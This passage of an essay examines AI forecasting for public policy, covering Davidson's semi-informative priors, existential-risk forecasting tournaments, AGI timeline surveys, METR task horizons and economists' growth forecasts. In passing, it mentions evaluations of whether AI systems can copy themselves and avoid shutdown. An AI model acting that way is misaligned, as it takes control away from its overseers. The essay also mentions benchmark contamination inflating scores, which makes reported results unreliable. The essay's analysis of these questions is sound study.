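Defenders of ranges reply that Alice should judge the bets as a package if she knows that both are coming. The package pays $5 at every probability in her range, so she accepts it. If she doesn't know about the reverse offer when she refuses the bet against AGI, her refusal is cautious and looks foolish only in hindsight. I find nothing wrong with that reply for bets that arrive together, but a ministry receives proposals over many years and rarely knows what the next one will be.

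 It can reduce the problem by reviewing the proposals it has refused as a group each time it sets a budget.

Ranges also need justification. Alice has to explain why hers starts at 10 percent rather than 5, and a sceptic can object that this choice is as arbitrary as picking a single number.

### A probability from failures alone

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy tries to derive a probability for AGI from very little evidence. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year how much effort went into AI and that AGI has still not arrived. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

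The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success within 16 years is about 20 percent.

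Davidson rejects this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent, although nothing about AI has changed.

The remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, which we can call f. In Davidson's preferred version, the chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is

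1 / (1/f + n)

To find the chance of success within m more years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2 percent, which matches Davidson's figure, as of 2020, for AGI by 2036. The table updates the calculation to 70 years of failure and covers the next ten years, assuming no system yet meets the definition.

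| First-year chance (f) | Years of research needed for an even chance of AGI | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.9% |

With f = 1/300, seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. So anyone who gets a very low probability from this method must have started out believing that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

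The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on f, and Davidson chooses f by looking at reference classes, so the reference class problem remains. Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build suggest a value from 1/3000 to 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society suggest less than 1/130, if history contains two of them. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak, favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and accepts that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

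The starting date matters less, as long as f is low. With f = 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9 percent if the count starts in 1956 and 12 percent if it starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With f = 1/1000, the chance is 1.5 percent for either starting date.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explainer, calls the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson concedes that research is not a series of identical trials. In a rival model, AGI required several steps in sequence, and after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. But both models were given the same chance of success in the first hundred years, so the comparison doesn't help in choosing f.

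The method also ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Someone impressed by progress since then could argue that the omission now makes the figures too low.

### Counting computing power instead of years

A trial could be a year or, if AI progress depends on computing power, a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop a single system.

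Davidson starts this count with the computing power one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much, and the computing power for GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, had cost about $4.6 million. Together, these changes equal roughly 4,100 successive 1 percent increases in computing power. For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that computing power will become another hundred times cheaper. This gives about 770 further increases if the most expensive system costs $100 million, and about 1,470 if it costs $100 billion.

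Each increase should have a much smaller chance of success than a year of research. Davidson's central assumptions imply that about 21 increases count as one year in a typical research field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 193 typical years, and the next 16 count as about 36 in the cheaper case or 69 in the more expensive one. With f = 1/300, the formula gives roughly 7 and 12 percent, close to the 7 and 13 percent in Davidson's tables. Counting calendar years gave 4.2 percent.

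Davidson's final central estimate for computing power is higher still, at 15 percent, mostly because it gives half the weight to versions that start counting much later than 1956. Counting researchers' work gives 8 percent. Davidson meant the $100 million case to be cautious, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

Davidson weights the approaches by intuition, combines them to estimate an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, and considers anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

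### How much the choices matter

We can infer a probability from the bets a person is willing to make, or calculate one from a record of failures using Davidson's formula. It is unclear how much that probability depends on choices the evidence doesn't settle, and whether those choices affect the decision.

Suppose the $20 billion loss will happen if AGI arrives within ten years, and the $1 billion measure would prevent it. The measure is worth buying if f = 1/100, which gives a 5.6 percent chance of AGI in that time, but not if f = 1/300, which gives 2.6 percent. Davidson considers both values reasonable, so the formula can't determine whether to buy the measure. If the measure cost $100 million, it would be worth buying at every value of f in the table, and if it cost $4 billion, it wouldn't be worth buying at any of them.

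## Whether contested probabilities can justify public policy

A private investor who can't tell whether a measure is worth its cost can follow a hunch and bear the loss. A government spends other people's money and can forbid things, so it owes reasons to people who would have decided differently. Premise 2 may therefore be more plausible as a claim about government, namely that officials should not base policy on a probability that many reasonable people reject.

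Narayanan and Kapoor defended a version of this claim in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology. They were writing about existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that it causes human extinction or something comparably final. They object to governments using forecasts of this risk, but not to academics or companies making them.

### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, a minister who stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes people an explanation. Those who benefit from open models would be giving them up to prevent a harm they may not believe in. If the minister's reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came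 from.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is too unlike any past event for that. Another is to deduce it from a trusted model. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable.

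Asteroid impact is one of the few catastrophic risks that scientists can estimate partly by calculation. Besides extrapolating from small impacts to large ones, they can use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide, and a sceptic can check each step. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimate that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people will lose control of AGI.

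A forecaster with no past cases and no model can still ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier predictions turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such track records for forecasts about elections and geopolitics, but not extinction, so they conclude that no existing estimate of extinction risk can justify a costly restriction.

### The 2022 tournament

The most serious attempt to produce such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They revised their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages, and the institute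 gave prizes for good reasoning.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and closer predictions earned better scores.

| Forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years (median) | 12% | 2.13% |
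| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people (median) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Middle half of the forecasts for that second outcome | 0.25% to 12% | near 0% to 1% |

Four months of discussion barely changed any participant's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if the participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is little danger of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

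The people who best predicted others' answers also gave lower risks of extinction, with medians of 0.24 percent for the top fifth of AI experts and 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters. But these groups were small, with five experts and sixteen superforecasters. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores mainly by predicting one another's answers, which may be easy in a small community whose members talk often.

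How a question is asked can affect estimates of risk more than who answers it. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of a percentage made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or firmer views. The institute also notes, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight.

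### What the institute has found since

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that over eight weeks the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

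The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which matters to a government that plans ten years ahead.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views of the risks by 2100. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because track records so far give almost no basis for choosing between 3 and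 0.38 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it surveys repeatedly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 12 percent from 2022, which came from different people and assumed no particular pace of progress.

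Forecasters thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. A minister can defend preparing for an event of that size without taking a position on extinction.

Governments may not wait for an agreed probability before acting. In a survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released.

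### How many forecasts it would take

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a long track record could not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, each predicting a different set of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same, but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, G's estimate is ten thousand times too high.

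Two common scoring rules ought to favour F. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

F and G use different rules only when the true probability is below 1 percent, which is true of one event in a hundred. On those events F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about 0.0025, so over all events it is about 0.000025. Luck makes the score on a single event vary by roughly 0.3, and makes the average over N events vary by about 0.3/√N. Reducing that to 0.000025 takes

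N = (0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 144 million events

Under the Brier score, F's average advantage is about 0.00000033, and the same calculation gives about 800 billion. These results match the figures of around a hundred million and a trillion from Narayanan and Kapoor, who conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

That conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either score. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent, so a tournament of only such events could distinguish F from G with about a thousand questions. Such a tournament would be difficult but conceivable. However, only 38 questions have been resolved so far, and skill at predicting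 dam failures or coups might not carry over to AI.

The logarithmic score penalises forecasters much more for underestimating a small probability than for overestimating it. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Her middle estimate is 0.01 percent, but she maximises her expected score by reporting the average of the three, 0.34 percent. Whether this counts as exaggeration depends on how the number is used. The average is correct for a cost-benefit calculation, where the middle estimate would understate the expected loss by a factor of 34.

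People who run forecasting tournaments have acknowledged some of these limits. Three months before the 2022 tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called such tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing existential risk estimates that people can act on. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the original superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions with quick answers. The goal was to predict as many events as possible with few false alarms. They contrast this with the approach of the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who would accept many false alarms to catch a threat to the whole system. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an extra inspection, but a great deal if it leads to a ban on a technology.

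### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

In 2023, before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Alexander named the opposite mistake in Astral Codex Ten. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" means inferring that because nobody can predict how a situation will go, it will be fine.

Counting scenarios is an unreliable way to estimate a risk, because anyone can lower the figure by inventing more scenarios. If an approaching alien ship could do a hundred different things, and only one of them is killing everyone, this method puts the chance of death at 1 percent. Another mistake is to treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who told the public to relax because they had found no studies showing that the new coronavirus spread between people, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

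Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to say 50 percent, even about a meaningless question such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". As with counting scenarios, the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about AI could give 50 percent to "AI kills everyone" and 50 percent to "it doesn't". If she then splits "AI kills everyone" into deliberate and accidental killing and treats all three possibilities as equally likely, her estimate of the chance of extinction rises to 67 percent. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify being calm about AI or choosing any particular probability.

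Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy. They say they largely agree with Alexander about giving probabilities to unique events, but object to the poor quality of these particular estimates. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader is right that this claim needs as much support as the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

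### What a refusal implies

A government that declines to name a probability still has to decide. If it goes by average costs and benefits and turns down a $1 billion measure that would prevent a $20 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 5 percent.

Governments don't always base decisions on averages. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty should acquit, and the acquittal doesn't mean the jury thinks he is innocent. Criminal courts demand strong proof because they treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Narayanan and Kapoor want a similarly demanding standard before the state restricts AI, and a government that adopts it could reject a ban without believing that the risk is tiny.

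Applying a jury's standard of proof to AI policy makes sense if wrongly restricting AI is much worse than wrongly leaving it alone, and anyone proposing that standard would need to defend this claim. A needless ban would deprive people of useful products and some companies of income. A later government could lift it, though some of the losses would remain. Wrongly leaving AI alone could kill people who never agreed to take the risk. Those people could reasonably reject a policy of doing nothing, just as a software company could reasonably reject a ban.

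Critics can call Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof one-sided. The two list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. But Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They reply that advocates use high estimates to argue for limiting people's freedom, so those estimates need justifying. If anybody proposed restrictions on the basis of low estimates, they would want equal scrutiny of those.

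The defence is reasonable if the state owes citizens a justification only when it restricts them. It is weaker if the state also owes them protection, as most people assume when they pay for an army or a fire service. Someone who accepts both duties would examine both the error of restricting people needlessly and the error of failing to protect them.

In either case the argument is strongest against bans. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts need less justification when a government is preparing for something like economic disruption. Few people, if any, lose freedom when a budget office models a future with much less revenue from wage taxes or a defence ministry strengthens its own networks. Both activities use taxpayers' money, so they need reasons, but not a probability that every reasonable person accepts.

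### Policies that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments address existential risk with policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence. Better security for hospital networks would be one such policy, since it also keeps out ordinary criminals. Ball's "no regrets" policy is based on much the same idea.

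A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Their proposed test guards against wasted effort but not against doing too little. A government could adopt every measure that passes and still be badly unprepared if the worried forecasters are right. The $1 billion measure fails the test because it would waste money if the risk were negligible, but it would be well worth the cost if the risk were 20 percent.

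The tournament suggests that people who disagree about the size of a risk can sometimes still agree on what to do next. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe this century was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. They put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI risk underfunded at the margin.

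### Arguing with people who reject the numbers

One argument for using numerical probabilities in government is that verbal ones can be worse. In 1961 US military planners told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the officer responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* records that he later thought his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder.

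Probability estimates can also mislead people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Her remark baffled specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts put precise figures on vague fears, and that officials then take only a vague fear from those figures.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests a way around some of these disagreements. He thinks people follow two different conventions when they give a probability. Some report what their model of the world implies, while others first adjust for the chance that the model leaves out something important. Ngo's example is someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They could have compared every science they knew and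 still missed computer science.

People who follow different conventions can end up arguing about how predictable the future is and never discuss AI. For example, one person says there is a 90 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, and the other replies that nobody can know such a thing. Ngo advises the first person to describe her model instead, for example by saying that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. If she makes a claim about the world itself, it should hold whether people make more or less allowance for the unknown. If she does give a number, she should say that it comes from her own model and that people who make a larger allowance would give a different one.

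Some readers doubted that the disagreement is only about communication. One pointed out that changing the 90 percent to "at least 10 percent" would not satisfy Cowen, because he rejects this whole way of reasoning about a new technology. Another observed that doubting your own model is reassuring only if you have some other reason to expect safety. Ngo's advice won't settle those disputes, but it would improve a government briefing. A minister who reads "most of the paths in this model end badly, and nobody has tested the model" can ask about the paths and the tests separately, whereas she couldn't tell which to ask about if the briefing said only "20 percent".

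### Probability and confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence an analyst has in it. Two equal estimates can call for different decisions if analysts have more confidence in one than in the other. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much the estimate might change with new information.

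Two hypothetical dams each have a 4 percent chance of failing. A failure would cost $100 million, and strengthening a dam would cost $5 million and remove the danger. Engineers know the first dam's chance of failing from the records of hundreds of similar dams. The second dam has a 10 percent chance of having a cracked foundation. If the foundation is cracked, the dam has a 40 percent chance of failing; otherwise, it is safe. The expected loss is $4 million for each dam, so neither is worth strengthening yet.

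Inspecting the first dam would be pointless because it could not improve the estimate. Inspecting the second is worth up to $3.5 million, because there is a one in ten chance of finding a crack, in which case the owner would spend $5 million to avoid an average loss of $40 million. The probability of failure is the same for both dams, but low confidence in the second estimate makes it worth paying for more information before deciding.

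Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI do badly on the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's measures, since the evidence is thin and opinions vary enormously. This looks like a reason to treat AI as the second dam and pay for inspections. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much such inspections might reveal by asking their two groups of forecasters to find questions, most of them due to be answered by 2030, that would change their minds. Both groups cared about whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But on average, the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. The tests may still be worth buying, because they cost little compared with a ban or a catastrophe. However, the forecasters will probably still disagree in 2030, so a government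 waiting for them to agree would still not have made its decision.

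## What has been forecast about AI, and how well

A government that plans before forecasters agree about the risk of extinction can still use their forecasts on narrower questions, such as when AI will match human workers, how long a task it will be able to complete and how fast the economy will grow. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Four sources of dates

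In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. Their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts therefore gave AGI by 2050 a roughly 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent), so their date for an even chance must be later.

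Metaculus is a site where anyone can make forecasts. Its questions need criteria that a judge can check, and Sarma and colleagues think its criteria for AGI set a lower bar than many definitions do. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test, in October 2032.

The AI Futures Project uses the most demanding standard for cognitive work, the level of the best human professionals. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the project's *AI 2027* scenario, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

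| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a fixed set of tests, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
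| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Late 2025 | About 2030 |

### Definitions and facts

Forecasts can depend heavily on the definition used, even when the same people make them. AI Impacts also asked the researchers it surveyed about the full automation of labour. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time employers would need to put such machines to work, and partly to the wording of the question. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

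Different definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, forecast when AI would match the best professionals. That is harder than outperforming the 90th percentile, the threshold the experts used, yet his date is about 20 years earlier than theirs. Under a shared definition, the two forecasts would probably have been even further apart.

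Experts also disagree when the definition leaves little room for argument. In 2025 the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. The question may be settled early, since OpenAI claimed a result in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. The claim needs checking before it counts as a solution.

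Much of the factual disagreement is about whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. One camp expects AGI from larger versions of current systems, because performance has improved predictably as developers added computing power and data. Another thinks these systems lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect, that more computing power will not supply. Developers may also run short of good training text, since one estimate is that they will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Both camps expect scores on familiar tests to keep rising, so those scores won't show which camp is right. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how the most expensive new systems handle problems unlike any in their training data.

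### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody has a track record on forecasting AGI itself. The closest thing to one is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 past predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

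Two of the dates above fit that pattern. The AI Impacts date was 24 years away when researchers gave it in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's was 24 years away in 2026. This may be a coincidence, because the two dates come from different groups. The Metaculus date for AGI doesn't fit, because it was about 50 years away in 2020 and about six in 2026.

Forecasters have more of a record on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and there they have mostly been too cautious. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Judgements about what AI can do can also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests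 on which AI was still well below expert level. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* When that tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, though on a slightly different set of problems.

High scores can exaggerate progress. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time on one popular multiple-choice test, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only later. A forecaster who predicted too low a score may therefore have underestimated AI progress by less than the score implies.

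Forecast dates for AGI have sometimes moved later. Kokotajlo's moved three years later within a year of *AI 2027*. The Metaculus date seems to have moved later too. Sarma and colleagues describe it as about five years away in 2025 but as 2033 in early 2026. By July it had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. Sarma and colleagues welcome such revisions as a sign that forecasters respond to evidence, and point out that 2030 is still far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. The revisions also show the risk of planning around a precise date. If a ministry had timed a purchase to Kokotajlo's first date, he would have revised that date by three years before the equipment arrived.

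### METR's task lengths

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can complete, which avoids having to define AGI. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks on their own. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in about half of its attempts. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for tasks that take people two hours, but it will fail about half of them.

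METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a little over five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 percent.

The doubling time depends on which years are included. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January figure, based only on the period since 2024, was 89 days. Later estimates, including one from the AI Futures Project in April 2026, are about four months.

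These differences change the dates a planner would get by extrapolating the trend. For AI to have an even chance of completing a 40-hour task, roughly a person's working week, the horizon must double three times from its November 2025 level of five hours. It would reach 40 hours in August 2026 if it doubles every 89 days, in November 2026 if it doubles every four months, and in August 2027 if it doubles every seven months.

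METR can't check the earlier dates with its current tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had already put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a system completes most of even the longest tasks, METR can't find the task length at which the system would fail half the time. A planner who wants to use this trend as a warning therefore needs someone to pay for tests with longer tasks.

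### AI's share of AI research

Rapid progress on long tasks would matter most if AI began doing the research that produces its successors. Most figures on this come from the companies that make the systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings.

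OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

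Outside measurements are useful because people who use AI every day can be wrong about whether it helps them. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about how useful current ones are.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that AI can do much of the work in a research project without producing research that experts accept.

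Even an accurate figure for the share of AI research done by AI would be hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that if each advance is harder to find than the last, companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace. They still suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research.

### What economists expect

A budget office can't work out how much tax revenue to expect from forecasts of AI capability alone. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and the economy separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

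Three scenarios describe what AI could do in 2030, but not how widely it would be used. If progress is slow, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. If progress is moderate, it can do almost all of those that take five days. If progress is rapid, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days, which would roughly meet the definition of AGI.

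On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
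| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52% | 45% | 50% |

For 2045–2049, the economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5 percent without assuming any particular rate of progress. An economy growing at 3.5 percent doubles in 20 years instead of 28. The AI specialists' median forecast for rapid progress was higher, at 5.3 percent, but no group's forecast came near a tenfold acceleration. Most participants therefore think something like AGI could exist for 20 years without being transformative, as measured by economic growth.

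A budget office might worry more about the last row of the table, because governments rely on wage taxes. Workers received about 55 percent of economic output in 2025.

The economists expected modest growth partly because earlier technologies spread slowly. They also cited an ageing population and the possibility that a shortage of energy or chips could hold AI back. Karger and colleagues suspect that some participants also stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, they found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be working or seeking work in 2050, compared with 62 percent today.

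### Effects or pace

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about the effects of AI than about its pace. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. To test this, they combined the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 and divided the variance, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
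| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

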